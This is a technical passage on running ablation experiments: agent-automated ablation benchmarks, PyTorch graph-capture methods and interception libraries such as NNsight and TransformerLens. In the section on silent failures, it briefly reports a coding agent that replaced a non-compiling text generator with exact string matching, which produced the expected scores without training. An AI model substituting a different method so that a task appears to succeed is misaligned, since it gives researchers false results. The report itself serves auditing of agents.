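μ + β √(ln(*T* + 1) / *n*),

where μ is the average reward from ablating *a* so far, *n* is how often the system has tried *a*, *T* is the total number of trials and β sets the weight on exploration. The reward is the size of the change in performance minus a charge for computing time. With random choices instead, the share of the five most important components that the system found fell from 93.3% to 53.3%.

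| | Reproduced the original (%) | Completed the ablation (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AblateCell | 96.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Human experts | 72.3 | 80.0 | 59.0 |
| RepoMaster, a coding agent | 69.4 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding agent | 15.7 | 45.8 | 9.7 |

The comparison's setup favours AblateCell. The experts had two hours per task and at most five debugging attempts, and the two coding agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, without AblateCell's library of domain knowledge.

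A task counts as completed if it finished without human help, whether or not the edit removed the right component. The 93.3% figure is not an independent check on whether the edits were correct, because the experts ranked the components after reviewing the ablation results, and an edit to the wrong part could have misled them too.

About half of AblateCell's failures came from trying to match a component's name to code. For example, one paper describes a "decomposed latent space" that is spread over several functions and fields in its code. The system tried ten times to remove it and never changed a file. This group also includes dynamic components, because "their concrete instantiation is not visible in the source code", but *AblateCell* gives no separate figure for them. About 30% of failures came from the software environment, including corrupted weight files, and about 20% came from edited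 code that crashed, for example because of mismatched shapes.

### How well do newer agents do?

Newer research agents routinely run the code they edit. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) instructs its ablation agent to run every variant it creates and counts an edit without an evaluation as a failure.

How often such runs produce a valid result depends heavily on the model running them. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents designed and ran experiments on training a language model. With GPT-5.2, 17 of 45 experiments yielded no valid result, largely because of failures in PyTorch's compiler and bugs in the test program. With Claude Opus, 1 of 37 failed. AlphaLab allows up to two repairs per experiment, and these fix most crashes.

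Reproducing a specific published result is harder. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 recent machine learning papers, along with whatever code, data and weights were released with each paper. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with all three. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself and 15% where it had to write the code.

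The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so a lack of time was rarely the obstacle.

These rates probably understate what agents can do now, because Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest public models. *AlphaLab* and *RECLAIM* suggest that strong models can increasingly get edited code to run but still have serious trouble making it run the intended experiment, though neither paper measures ablation in particular.

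### Crashes and silent failures

A crash is the easier failure to deal with, since the program stops and the error message usually gives the line where it broke. It can still distort a study if the researcher drops the failed runs. Some of the variants that Fostiropoulos and Itti trained ran out of memory, and the dataset and the model's internal width were the best predictors of this. The runs that finished therefore over-represented small models.

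A silent failure produces an ordinary-looking number for the wrong experiment. Agents can cause one while fixing a crash. *Beyond Execution* (2026) audits whether agents carry out the experiment they were given. In one case, a text generator would not compile, so the agent replaced it with a search for exactly matching strings, which reached the expected scores without any training. On the audit's composite score, the best system got 58.8 and the coding agent Claude Code got 51.0.

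In an ablation, an agent might get rid of a missing-expert error by sending the missing expert's tokens to another expert. The program would run, but the result would reflect the substitution as well as the removal. *Agon* (2026) reports that experiments can continue with a method that differs from the plan, and that nobody notices unless they compare the code with the plan.

People make the same mistake. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes an ablation of a language model's input that was supposed to break the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it. The researchers had made a consistent one-to-one substitution, which left every link intact. They had written a full draft around the result before they measured how many links had survived and discovered the error. After they corrected the ablation, only one of the two claims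 based on it held up.

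## Can the whole computation be captured as a graph before the ablation?

An experimenter can't ablate a component by deleting lines of code if the component has no line of its own. A computational graph lists every operation as a separate node, so an experimenter with a model's complete graph could replace any component's node and leave the rest unchanged. Graph capture means turning a model's program into such a graph.

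PyTorch's developers built their capture tools mainly for speed, because a compiler that has the whole graph can merge operations that eager execution runs one at a time. For an ablation, the graph also has to contain the right operations for every input in the experiment. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PyTorch 2*, use a short function to show why this is hard:

```python
def f(x):
    if len(torch.nonzero(x)) > 1:    # more than one entry differs from zero
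        return x + 1
    return x - 1
```

Suppose the experimenter wants to ablate the addition. The function returns [2, 2] for the input [1, 1], but for [0, 0] it returns [−1, −1] without running the addition. PyTorch has had four main methods of capturing a function like this, and they treat the `if` differently.

### Recording one run

`torch.jit.trace` runs the function on an example input, records the tensor operations and returns the recording as a graph that can run on other inputs. The recording happens in PyTorch's C++ code, beneath Python, so it contains no `if` statements or loops. Recorded on [0, 0], the function becomes

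```python
def f_recorded(x):
    torch.nonzero(x)
    return x - 1
```

The graph still finds the nonzero entries but never uses the result. For [1, 1] it returns [0, 0] instead of [2, 2]. It has no addition to ablate, and ablating the subtraction would show an effect on [1, 1], even though the real function never subtracts for that input.

The toy model would have the same problem. If the example token used expert 2 and made three passes through the repeated block, the graph would use expert 2 and three passes for every later token. Comparing the graph's output with the model's on the example token would not reveal the problem, because the two agree there.

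### Parsing the source

`torch.jit.script` reads the function's source code without running it and translates it into TorchScript, a restricted version of Python that PyTorch can store as a graph. The translation keeps the `if` and both branches, so the graph gives the right answer for both inputs and the experimenter can ablate the addition. Undecidability does not prevent this, because translation does not require predicting which branch will run.

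Python is the obstacle to capturing the whole computation as a graph. TorchScript supports only part of the language, and a single unsupported construct makes the whole program fail. Ansel and colleagues heard of developers spending weeks or months adapting one large model to TorchScript.

PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10, released in January 2026, and recommends `torch.export` in place of `torch.jit.trace` and `torch.jit.script`. According to the *PyTorch 2.10.0 Release Notes*, `torch.jit` may not work at all in Python 3.14.

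### Tracing with a stand-in

`torch.fx` runs the function on a proxy, an object that stands in for the input but holds no numbers. Each operation on the proxy adds a node to the graph. When the program needs an actual number, as the example does at `len`, the tracer raises an error. PyTorch's *torch.fx* explains how to record `len` as an ordinary call, but tracing then fails at the `if`, because its condition is still a proxy. The experimenter therefore gets no graph, which is safer than getting a wrong one.

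An `if` that depends only on the model's settings causes no error, and the tracer records only the branch that the settings select. The tracer also unrolls loops over a fixed list of layers, so a version of the toy model with only plain blocks would produce a complete graph. The routed and repeated blocks would both stop the tracer.

Once there is a graph, an ablation takes a few lines. This function zeroes the output of every direct call to `torch.relu`:

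```python
def zero_relus(gm):
    for node in gm.graph.nodes:
        if node.target == torch.relu:
            node.target = torch.zeros_like    # same shape, all zeros
    gm.recompile()
    return gm

ablated = zero_relus(torch.fx.symbolic_trace(model))
```

The call to `recompile` is easy to forget. Without it, the model keeps running the code that PyTorch generated from the old graph, so the measured effect of the ablation is exactly zero.

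Symbolic tracing can also produce a wrong graph without raising an error. If the function adds `torch.rand(10)` to its input, the tracer draws the random numbers once and stores them as a constant. A resample ablation written inside the function could therefore use the same replacement in every run. The graph also leaves out updates to Python variables, so a counter of how often a component runs would increase once, during tracing, and then stay fixed.

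Tracing can also leave dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, permanently on. If a model calls the dropout function directly and the experimenter traces the model in training mode, the graph keeps dropping activations after they switch it to evaluation mode. Dropout written as a module still responds to the switch, because the tracer leaves standard PyTorch modules intact.

### Capturing pieces while Python runs

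TorchDynamo, the capture system behind `torch.compile`, was released with PyTorch 2 in March 2023. Python translates a function's source into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, before executing it. Dynamo intercepts the function just before execution, goes through the bytecode one instruction at a time and collects the tensor operations into the same kind of graph that `torch.fx` produces.

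The result is valid only under certain conditions, which Dynamo stores as guards. Ansel and colleagues give this example:

```python
def g(x, y):
    z = torch.cat([x, y])            # join two tensors end to end
    if z.size(0) > 2:
        return z.mul(2)
    return z.add(2)
```

If `x` and `y` have two entries each, Dynamo captures the multiplication and adds a guard requiring their combined length to exceed 2. If they have one entry each in a later call, the guard fails and Dynamo captures a second graph, which contains the addition. Other guards check types, settings and the list of layers in a model.

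Dynamo has to check the guards before it runs the graph. It can check lengths, which are known in advance, but the condition in `f` depends on the numbers inside the tensor. Dynamo therefore makes a graph break, which means it ends the current graph, lets ordinary Python evaluate the `if`, and resumes capture in whichever branch Python takes. On [0, 0] it captures the subtraction. The addition has no node until an input such as [1, 1] reaches it, but the function returns the right answer for both inputs.

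| Method, applied to `f` with the input [0, 0] | What it captures | Result when [1, 1] comes next |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.jit.trace` | The subtraction only | [0, 0], which is wrong |
| `torch.jit.script` | Both branches | [2, 2] |
| `torch.fx` | Nothing, because tracing stops with an error | None |
| TorchDynamo | The subtraction, as one piece | [2, 2], after capturing the addition |

An experimenter can edit the pieces as they appear. `torch.compile` accepts a custom backend, which is a function that receives each captured graph and returns the code to run in its place:

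```python
ablated = torch.compile(
    model, backend=lambda gm, example_inputs: zero_relus(gm).forward)
```

Dynamo calls the backend for every new piece, so the ablation also covers branches that no earlier input had taken. The ablation misses any operation that Python runs between the pieces. Dynamo also limits how many compiled versions of a function it stores, and beyond that limit Python runs the original function without the ablation. In a long experiment with varied inputs, the ablation could therefore stop partway through.

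### How much of a real model does capture cover?

Ansel and colleagues tested TorchScript and Dynamo on 188 models in August 2023. The models included some from TorchBench, a varied set from open-source projects, and some from TIMM, a library of image models.

| | TorchBench | Hugging Face | TIMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 80 | 46 | 62 |
| TorchScript worked | 36 | 0 | 61 |
| Dynamo worked | 74 | 46 | 62 |
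| Dynamo produced a single graph | 52 | 41 | 62 |
| Average number of graphs per working model | 21.1 | 7.7 | 1 |

TorchScript failed on every Hugging Face model because they return their results in a container type it doesn't support. It did well on TIMM models because TIMM's maintainers had adapted them to work with TorchScript.

Dynamo worked on 97% of all the models but produced a single graph for only 82%. It split the other models it handled into several graphs. These splits matter little for speed, since even on TorchBench the average graph contained about 250 operations. They matter more for ablation because they often fall at the decisions that make a component dynamic. The three most common causes were data-dependent branches, calls to other libraries, and conversions of tensors into Python values.

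Dynamo has improved since then. It used to resume only in the outermost function after a break, so one break inside several nested calls caused further breaks in each call around it. PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks 2025 Update* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, a fix reduced the breaks from 18 to 9 in one benchmark model and from 9 to 2 in another.

The fix removes duplicates but leaves the original break in place. PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025) calls the break at a data-dependent `if` "fundamental" and says Dynamo is unlikely ever to trace through one. Even a `print` statement breaks the graph by default, so an experimenter who adds one to check an ablation changes the pieces they are editing. The headline features of version 2.15, released in October (PyTorch, 2026), concern speed, hardware and communication between processors.

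### Keeping both branches in the graph

If the experimenter can rewrite the model, there are ways to put both branches into one graph. In *So you want to control flow in PT2*, ezyang, a PyTorch developer, compares several of them. Two suit the example:

```python
def f_cond(x):       # the graph contains both branches, and one runs
    return torch.cond(torch.count_nonzero(x) > 1,
                      lambda x: x + 1, lambda x: x - 1, (x,))

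def f_where(x):      # the graph contains both branches, and both run
    return torch.where(torch.count_nonzero(x) > 1, x + 1, x - 1)
```

`torch.cond` stores the condition and both branches in one operation, and runs only the branch that the condition selects. The two branches must return outputs of the same shape and data type, and neither may modify its inputs. PyTorch still classifies `torch.cond` as a prototype.

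Each branch also becomes a separate graph inside the main one. The `zero_relus` function above loops over only the main graph, so it would miss every `torch.relu` inside a branch unless it also looped over the inner graphs.

`torch.where` has fewer restrictions but needs more computing time, because both branches run for every input. If a layer normally uses 8 of its 128 experts, running all of them takes 16 times as much expert computation.

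Running both branches also changes what an experimenter records. Suppose they collect the addition's output on [0, 0] and [1, 1] to mean-ablate it. In `f_where` the addition runs on both inputs and outputs [1, 1] and [2, 2], so the mean is [1.5, 1.5]. The original function uses the addition only for the second input, so the mean over the inputs that use it is [2, 2]. To get [2, 2] from `f_where`, the experimenter also has to record the condition and leave out the runs whose output `torch.where` discards.

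A third option is to wrap the difficult code in a custom operator, which appears in the graph as a single node. This gives a complete graph with little rewriting, but the experimenter can ablate only the whole operator.

Choosing among many experts with `torch.cond` requires nested conditionals. PyTorch (2026) described this nesting as a practical barrier for mixture-of-experts models when it introduced `torch.switch` in September. `torch.switch` takes a list of branches and a number that selects one of them, so tokens routed to different experts need separate calls. PyTorch's *Control Flow* (2026) lists `torch.switch` as a prototype too.

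`torch.switch` also replaces a number outside the list's range with the nearest valid one. This would hide the mistake of deleting expert 2 from the toy model's list. A token that selects expert 3 would no longer crash the program, because `torch.switch` would change the 3 to 2, which is the former expert 3's new position.

### Ablating named nodes with graphpatch

graphpatch is a Python library that captures a model with `torch.compile` and lets the user ablate nodes by name. graphpatch gives an example that zeroes one multiplication inside an activation function, which has no module of its own:

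```python
pg = PatchableGraph(model, **inputs, use_cache=False)
with pg.patch({"transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3": [ZeroPatch()]}):
    output = pg(**inputs)
```

The model returns to normal when the `with` block ends. The library applies a node's patches in order, so a `ZeroPatch` followed by an `AddPatch` containing the component's average output performs a mean ablation. Users can also adjust the added value by gradient descent, as Li and Janson's optimal ablation requires.

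graphpatch gives repeated calls separate names. If a model calls the layer `linear` twice, the graph contains `linear_0` and `linear_1`, and the user can ablate one without the other. This solves the problem of naming the second pass when the number of passes is fixed. The toy model's repeated block has no fixed number, so its capture would probably fail.

When graphpatch fails to capture a module, it wraps the original code, and the user can then change only the module's inputs, outputs, weights and other stored tensors. According to graphpatch's *Notes on compilation*, the library does this without a warning unless the user sets `error_on_compilation_failure=True`. Users can also write the graph for a difficult type of module by hand.

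According to the version history in Safety CLI's *Graphpatch*, the strict setting also raises an error if the example input never reaches some module, unless the user allows this. This is useful for mixture-of-experts models because an experimenter would learn that the example had left some experts unused.

The graphpatch library may no longer be maintained. The latest version that Safety CLI lists, 0.2.3, added support for PyTorch 2.5, ten releases before the current one. According to *graphpatch 0.2.3*, a page on Python's public package index (PyPI), that version supports Python only up to 3.12. It may still work for older models in an environment with older software. Tools that intercept values in the running model, such as NNsight, don't need a captured graph.

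### Why one graph per path is impossible

Guards let Dynamo keep a separate graph for each path through a program, which works well when there are only a few paths. ezyang gives the example of a loop that can run between 1 and 32 times, which needs 32 graphs. Routing produces far too many paths to keep a graph for each one.

Consider a model with 48 routed layers, each of which sends a token to 8 of 128 experts. The number of possible choices in one layer is

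128! / (8! · 120!) ≈ 1.43 × 10¹².

The layers choose separately, so the number of combinations for one token is that figure to the 48th power, or about 10⁵⁸³. An experiment on a trillion tokens could reach at most 10¹² of them, which is still far too many graphs to capture.

The number is so large because each graph covers a whole path. If capture breaks at every router, the experimenter needs one graph per expert, 48 × 128 = 6,144 in all, plus the pieces in between. Python can combine these into any of the 10⁵⁸³ paths. This is enough for many ablations, which need only a place to intervene on an expert and a record of the tokens that reach it.

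A single graph can cover every path if the program treats routing as data. The model then stores the weights of all the experts in one tensor, and the router's choice is a position in that tensor. If each expert in the toy model were just one matrix, the end of the routed block could be

```python
best = scores.argmax(dim=-1, keepdim=True)       # remains a tensor
w = self.weights.index_select(0, best)[0]        # look up one expert's matrix
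return x + scores[best] * (w @ x)
```

The code has no `if` and no conversion to a Python integer, so the operations are the same for every token. But the graph no longer has a node for expert 2. Its only multiplication by expert weights, `w @ x`, is used for all four experts, so zeroing that node would ablate whichever expert was selected for the token.

To ablate expert 2 alone, the experimenter can multiply the result by a mask that contains a 0 for that expert and a 1 for the others:

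```python
keep = torch.tensor([1., 1., 0., 1.])
return x + keep[best] * scores[best] * (w @ x)
```

Setting `self.weights[2]` to zero would have the same effect in this example, but not if the experts also added a constant, because the constant would remain. Either way, the experimenter has to learn from the model's code which part of the tensor belongs to expert 2, since the graph shows only a lookup.

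## How do researchers intercept a network while it runs?

An experimenter can ablate a component without a complete graph of the model by attaching code that replaces the component's output when the run reaches it. The model otherwise runs as usual, and its Python code selects the branches and experts. Tools for attaching code differ mainly in where they allow it, from whole modules to single operations.

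### Module hooks

PyTorch lets users attach hooks to any module. A hook is a function that can read or change the values passing through a point in the model. A forward pre-hook runs just before the module and can change its input. A forward hook runs just after the module, and any value it returns replaces the module's output.

This code uses a forward hook to ablate expert 2 in the toy model's routed block:

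```python
runs = 0

def zero_output(module, args, output):
    global runs
    runs += 1
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

handle = model.blocks[1].experts[2].register_forward_hook(zero_output)
results = []
for x in tokens:
    runs = 0
    y = model(x)
    results.append((y, runs))     # runs stays 0 if another expert took the token
handle.remove()
```

When the router picks expert 2, the block adds zero to its input and returns the input unchanged. The router still produces four scores and every expert keeps its number, so the hook avoids the errors that deleting the expert from the list would cause. When the router picks another expert, `zero_output` never runs and the model gives its normal output.

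PyTorch raises no error if a hook never runs, so the code counts the calls. The experimenter can also use the counts to average over only the tokens that reached expert 2, so that the others don't dilute the effect.

The expert still runs, and the hook then discards its output, so the ablation saves no computing time. Any side effects of the expert, such as drawing random numbers, still happen. The hook stays attached until the experimenter removes it. If the loop crashes before then in an interactive session, the next experiment starts with expert 2 already ablated.

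The main limitation of hooks is that they attach only to modules. *TorchLens* (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) gives the example of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A programmer can write ReLU as a module or as a plain function call. Both compute the same thing, but researchers can attach a hook only to the module.

In the toy model, hooks can change the router's raw scores and the expert's output. They can't change the softmax between the two, because the program calls it as a function. A hook on `blocks.2.step` reaches the repeated layer but runs on every pass, so it has to count calls to act only on the second pass.

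### Recording every operation with TorchLens

TorchLens, a package that Taylor and Kriegeskorte built for comparing networks with each other and with brains, intercepts functions instead of modules. PyTorch has a limited set of elementary operations, from which programs build nearly everything else. Before a run, TorchLens temporarily replaces every PyTorch function that returns a tensor with a wrapped version. In outline:

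```python
def wrapped_function(*args, **kwargs):
    out = original_function(*args, **kwargs)
    log(original_function, args, out)      # the operation, its inputs and its result
    return out
```

TorchLens also tags each output tensor with an identifier. When a later function receives that tensor, TorchLens uses the tag to identify the operation that produced it. These links form the computational graph of the run. Hooks on the modules record which module each operation belongs to. After the run, TorchLens restores the original functions.

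For the toy model, the record would include the softmax and the additions, with no change to the model's code. Some earlier packages could also record plain function calls, but Taylor and Kriegeskorte found that these packages worked only for models whose graph is the same in every run. They would not work for the toy model because of its repeated block.

TorchLens names each layer by its type, its position among layers of that type and its position overall. For example, `relu_3_6` is the third ReLU and the sixth layer in the run. A number after a colon identifies the pass, so `conv2d_3_7:2` is the second pass through a convolution. This gives the second pass through `step` in the toy model its own name.

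These names can mislead an experimenter who compares runs. Suppose one token uses expert 0 and the next uses expert 2. The experts have the same structure and run at the same point, so their layers get the same default names in both records. TorchLens also labels layers with their module addresses, such as `blocks.1.experts.2`, which identify the expert.

**Repeated passes.** To number passes, TorchLens has to decide when two operations count as the same layer. It follows three rules:

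- Operations that use the same trained weights are always passes of one layer.
- Identical operations next to such a layer, such as a ReLU after each pass, are also passes of one layer.
- Operations without weights count as passes only if they repeat as an unbroken sequence. If X, Y and Z are such operations, XYZXYZ contains two passes of each, but XYZAXYZ does not.

Under the first two rules, the toy model's `step` layers and the additions after them would each count as one layer with several passes. Taylor and Kriegeskorte call the rules conventions, since a list of operations fully describes the network without referring to repeated layers. So for operations without weights, what counts as "the second pass" depends partly on the definition used.

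When a program tests a tensor in an `if` statement, TorchLens marks the operation that produced the true-or-false value and labels the calculation leading to it. In the toy model, it would mark the halting test but probably not the choice of expert, because the program makes that choice by converting a position into an integer, without an `if` statement.

The 2023 paper describes only recording, so an experimenter would use that version to find the target and another tool to ablate it.

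Saving every activation of a large model can take more memory than the computer has. Taylor and Kriegeskorte therefore suggest recording the structure first, without the values, and then saving only the layers of interest.

### Writing the intervention as ordinary code with NNsight

NNsight can both read and change values. It wraps a PyTorch model in an object with the same tree of names and gives each module an `.input` and an `.output`. The experimenter uses these inside a `with` block as though the values already existed:

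```python
from nnsight import NNsight

wrapped = NNsight(model)
with wrapped.trace(x):
    scores = wrapped.blocks[1].router.output
    if int(scores.argmax()) == 2:
        wrapped.blocks[1].experts[2].output[:] = 0
    y = wrapped.output.save()
```

This code does the same ablation of expert 2 as before. It reads the router's scores first and requests the expert's output only if that expert is about to run. The softmax doesn't change which score is highest, so the test matches the model's routing. Calling `save` keeps a value after the block ends.

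*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of NNsight's two designs. In that design, NNsight first recorded the operations in the block as an intervention graph, without running them. It then joined that graph to the model's graph and ran the two together. It joined them with getters, which carried values from the model into the experiment, and setters, which carried values from the experiment back into the model.

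The combined graph could not contain a cycle. An experimenter could copy layer 2's output into layer 5, but could not write a value computed from layer 5's output into layer 2, because layer 5 depends on layer 2.

Users could send the graph to another computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also built NDIF, a service that runs such experiments on models too large for most researchers' hardware. But as in define-and-run libraries, an `if` that depended on the model's values needed a special operation.

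NNsight's guide for version 0.5 and later describes a different design. It runs the experimenter's code in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that can pause while another continues:

1. NNsight extracts the code from the `with` block, compiles it and starts it in the new thread.
2. When the code requests a module's output, its thread waits.
3. The model runs until it reaches that module, where a hook hands over the output.
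4. The model waits while the code reads or changes the value.
5. When the code requests another value or finishes, the model continues.

The code therefore works with real tensors and can use ordinary `if` statements and loops. In the example, the model pauses after the router, and the code reads the four scores before it determines whether to wait for expert 2.

The model runs only forwards, so the code has to request modules in the order they run. If it requests layer 5 before layer 1, layer 1 has already finished by the time the code requests it. nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* calls this a critical rule, and NNsight's guide lists an `OutOfOrderError` for breaking it.

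Suppose the experimenter leaves out the `if` and the token goes to expert 0, so expert 2 never runs. The code waits for expert 2 until the model finishes, and NNsight then raises a `ValueError` stating that the run finished without providing the value. This is safer than a plain hook, which would never fire and would raise no error. But the line that saves `y` comes after the failed request, so the experimenter also loses the model's output for that token.

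When a language model generates text, it runs once for each new token, and NNsight lets the experimenter loop over these steps. If the loop has no upper limit, it keeps waiting for another step after the model has stopped. NNsight then skips all the code after the loop, including any measurements, and gives only a warning. NNsight's page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, recommends a loop with a fixed range.

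**Operations inside a module.** To reach a function call, the experimenter uses `.source`. NNsight then rewrites the module's `forward` method so that each call in it has a name, an input and an output. Under its naming pattern, the softmax in the routed block would be

```python
wrapped.blocks[1].source.torch_softmax_0.output
```

Printing `.source` in NNsight shows the method's code with the names of its calls beside it. Since the names come from the code, they include calls in branches that a given input doesn't take. In NNsight's example, the GPT-2 attention layer has one call in an `if` branch and another in the `else` branch, and only one of them runs.

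**Skipping a module.** NNsight can also prevent a module from running:

```python
with wrapped.trace(x):
    wrapped.blocks[1].skip(wrapped.blocks[0].output)
    y = wrapped.output.save()
```

Here the data passes from block 0 to block 2, so neither the router nor any expert runs. This saves computing time and avoids their side effects, but the experimenter can't read anything inside the skipped block. To find out which expert the token would have used, the experimenter needs a separate run with the block intact.

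NNsight can process a normal copy and an ablated copy of a prompt in one run if the model accepts several inputs at once. This is convenient for most networks, but where tokens compete for the same expert, the two copies could affect each other's routing, so separate runs are safer.

According to NNsight's guide, opening a `with` block takes about 0.3 milliseconds, and each value the code requests adds 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds. Saving the outputs of 12 layers takes about 6 milliseconds with a separate block for each layer and about 0.7 milliseconds with a single block for all of them.

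Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the running times of four libraries on activation patching, which replaces activations with values from another input. On Llama-3.1-8B, the times differed by no more than 6%. On the smaller GPT2-XL, TransformerLens took almost three times as long as the others. TransformerLens has changed substantially since the version they tested.

### Wrapping the original model with TransformerLens

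TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, used to get around the limits of module hooks by rewriting the models. Every supported architecture had to fit into one implementation, `HookedTransformer`, which had hook points at the values researchers commonly study.

Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the project changed course because each new architecture took a lot of work to reimplement, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. If there were such a difference, an ablation result would describe TransformerLens's copy but might not describe the published model.

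Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds hook points to it through a wrapper called TransformerBridge. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen families of models, and version 3.0 supports 48 architectures. An ablation looks like this:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

def zero(value, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(value)

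logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.mlp.hook_out", zero)])
```

The name `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` is the same in every architecture that has that layer, so one script can run the same ablation on many models. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also lists hook points that are not module outputs, including the attention scores before and after the softmax.

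**What a developer has to declare.** Hugging Face models name their parts differently, so TransformerBridge needs an architecture adapter, a Python class that connects the common names to the parts of one architecture. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* lists what its author has to supply:

| Declaration | What it specifies | Example for a Llama-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Properties of the architecture | The kind of normalization, and how the model encodes token positions |
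| Component mapping | The type and location of each part | `mlp.out` is a linear layer that Hugging Face calls `down_proj` |
| Weight conversions | How to rearrange the weights | Splitting one attention matrix into a matrix for each head |

According to the guide, developers should read every constructor and `forward` method in the Hugging Face code before writing an adapter. The adapter is therefore another description of the model that is fixed before the run. Researchers can use TransformerBridge's common names without reading the model's code only because the adapter's developer has read it. If the developer overlooked a component, it has no common name.

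Wrapping the original model doesn't remove all reimplementation, because some adapters redo part of a computation to expose values inside it. The guide warns that such code can differ from the original in the order of operations, or miss steps that Hugging Face runs only under certain conditions, such as when a fast attention routine is in use. TransformerLens provides a tool that runs the original and wrapped models side by side and compares their activations.

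**Older ablations can give different results.** `HookedTransformer` changed the weights when it loaded a model, in ways meant to leave the predictions alone. TransformerBridge keeps the original weights. Suppose a normalization layer outputs *gn* + *b*, where *n* is its rescaled input and *g* and *b* come from training. The next layer multiplies this by *W* and adds *c*:

*W*(*gn* + *b*) + *c* = (*Wg*)*n* + (*Wb* + *c*).

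The original model computes the left side, while `HookedTransformer` computed the right side, with *g* and *b* folded into the next layer. The two sides are equal until the experimenter zeroes the normalization layer's output. In the original model that output is *gn* + *b*, so zeroing it leaves *c*. In `HookedTransformer` it is only *n*, so zeroing it leaves *Wb* + *c*. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old treatment of the weights.

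The old hook names also need checking. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid` as old names for `attn.hook_out`, but in `HookedTransformer` they held different values. `hook_attn_out` was the attention layer's output, and `hook_resid_mid` was that output added to the data passing through the block, so zeroing `hook_resid_mid` removes much more. Both values have the same shape, so an old script would run with either one. The experimenter can print a few numbers to see which one the hook receives.

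### pyvene and Flax

pyvene is another PyTorch library built on hooks. The experimenter writes a configuration that states which activations to collect or overwrite, and pyvene attaches the hooks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it as working at a higher level than NNsight and note that it can run on top of NNsight.

JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, needs a different approach. Many JAX models use Flax, a library of network layers. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* explains that in its compact style of writing a model, the values between layers are not directly accessible. The programmer can expose a value by adding a call to `sow`:

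```python
x = nn.relu(x)
self.sow("intermediates", "after_relu", x)
```

Flax's `sow` call stores a value and leaves the computation unchanged, so an experimenter has to edit the model's code to read a value and edit it again to ablate one. Flax's newer interface can collect intermediate values throughout a model without individual `sow` calls, an approach its documentation compares to a sledgehammer. Penzai, another JAX library, also lets users modify the model's graph.

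| Method | What it can read | What it can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module hooks | Inputs and outputs of modules that run | The same values | The experimenter has to count calls and remove the hooks |
| TorchLens (2023) | Every PyTorch operation in one run that returns a tensor | Nothing | Memory for the saved values |
| NNsight | Inputs and outputs of modules, and of calls inside them | The same values, or whether a module runs | About 0.3 ms per block of code, and requests in order of execution |
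| TransformerLens 3 | The hook points that an adapter provides | The same values | A handwritten adapter for each architecture |
| pyvene | Activations of the modules in its configuration | The same activations | Writing the configuration |
| Flax's `sow` | Values the programmer chose to store | Nothing | Editing the model's code |

### When interception points disappear

All of these methods work only if the program reaches the point where the experimenter attached code. Faster ways of running a model often skip that point or remove it.

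PyTorch runs a module's hooks when the program calls `layer(x)` but not when it calls `layer.forward(x)`. NNsight relies on this difference when an experimenter applies the model's last layer to a middle layer's output to see what the model would predict at that stage. It makes this extra call through `forward` to avoid triggering the last layer's hooks. An ablation hook would also fail to run if the model's own code called `forward` directly.

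If the experimenter attaches a hook before calling `torch.compile`, TorchDynamo can capture the hook's operations together with the module's. But to save time, PyTorch 2.0 by default did not check whether hooks had changed since the capture, so a hook attached after the first compiled run could have no effect, and one that the experimenter had removed could keep ablating. Running the model without compilation avoids both problems.

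**Fused kernels.** In some models, NNsight's `.source` can intercept the call to PyTorch's fast attention function and change its output, but it can't access the attention weights inside the fused kernel. TorchLens wraps the same function from outside, so it would also record the call as a single operation.

It is easy to save the wrong value. An example in NNsight's guide is meant to extract attention weights, but it saves the first value that the attention function returns. The guide's own listing of the code shows that the first value is the layer's output and the second is the weights. The example would therefore save the wrong tensor without raising an error. With the `sdpa` setting, the second value is empty, so saving it wouldn't capture the weights either.

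A fused routine can also leave a module unused. For example, a library might replace an MLP's `forward` method with one that computes the activation function and the next multiplication together. The activation module may still be in the module tree and accept a hook, but the program no longer calls it. Counting how many times the hook runs would show this.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that serving engines such as vLLM gave no access to a model's internals. NNsight now has a wrapper for vLLM that lets experimenters read and change hidden values, the scores for the next token and the sampled tokens.

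Module names in an inference engine such as vLLM can differ from those in the Hugging Face version of the same model. NNsight's examples read GPT-2's scores from `lm_head.output` under Hugging Face and from `logits.output` under vLLM. An engine may also record GPU operations and replay them without rerunning the Python code, so that an ordinary hook runs only during the recording.

Splitting a model over several GPUs can also make an ablation incomplete. On NDIF, each process receives the whole experiment but holds only a slice of the weights. A plain hook in one process might therefore capture only part of a layer's output, and zeroing that part would ablate only a fraction of the component.

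Speed is still a good reason for researchers to use these engines. *vLLM-Lens* describes an interpretability tool for vLLM and reports that it ran 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens in a benchmark. The tool was about 20% slower than vLLM running without extracting activations. Its developers had tuned it on the cluster where they ran the test, and they expected a newer vLLM version of NNsight to be about as fast on a single machine.

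Speed matters most for components that rarely run. If 3 tokens in 1,000 reach an expert, collecting 1,000 examples of its output takes about 333,000 tokens.

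## What does an ablation measure when it changes the path taken?

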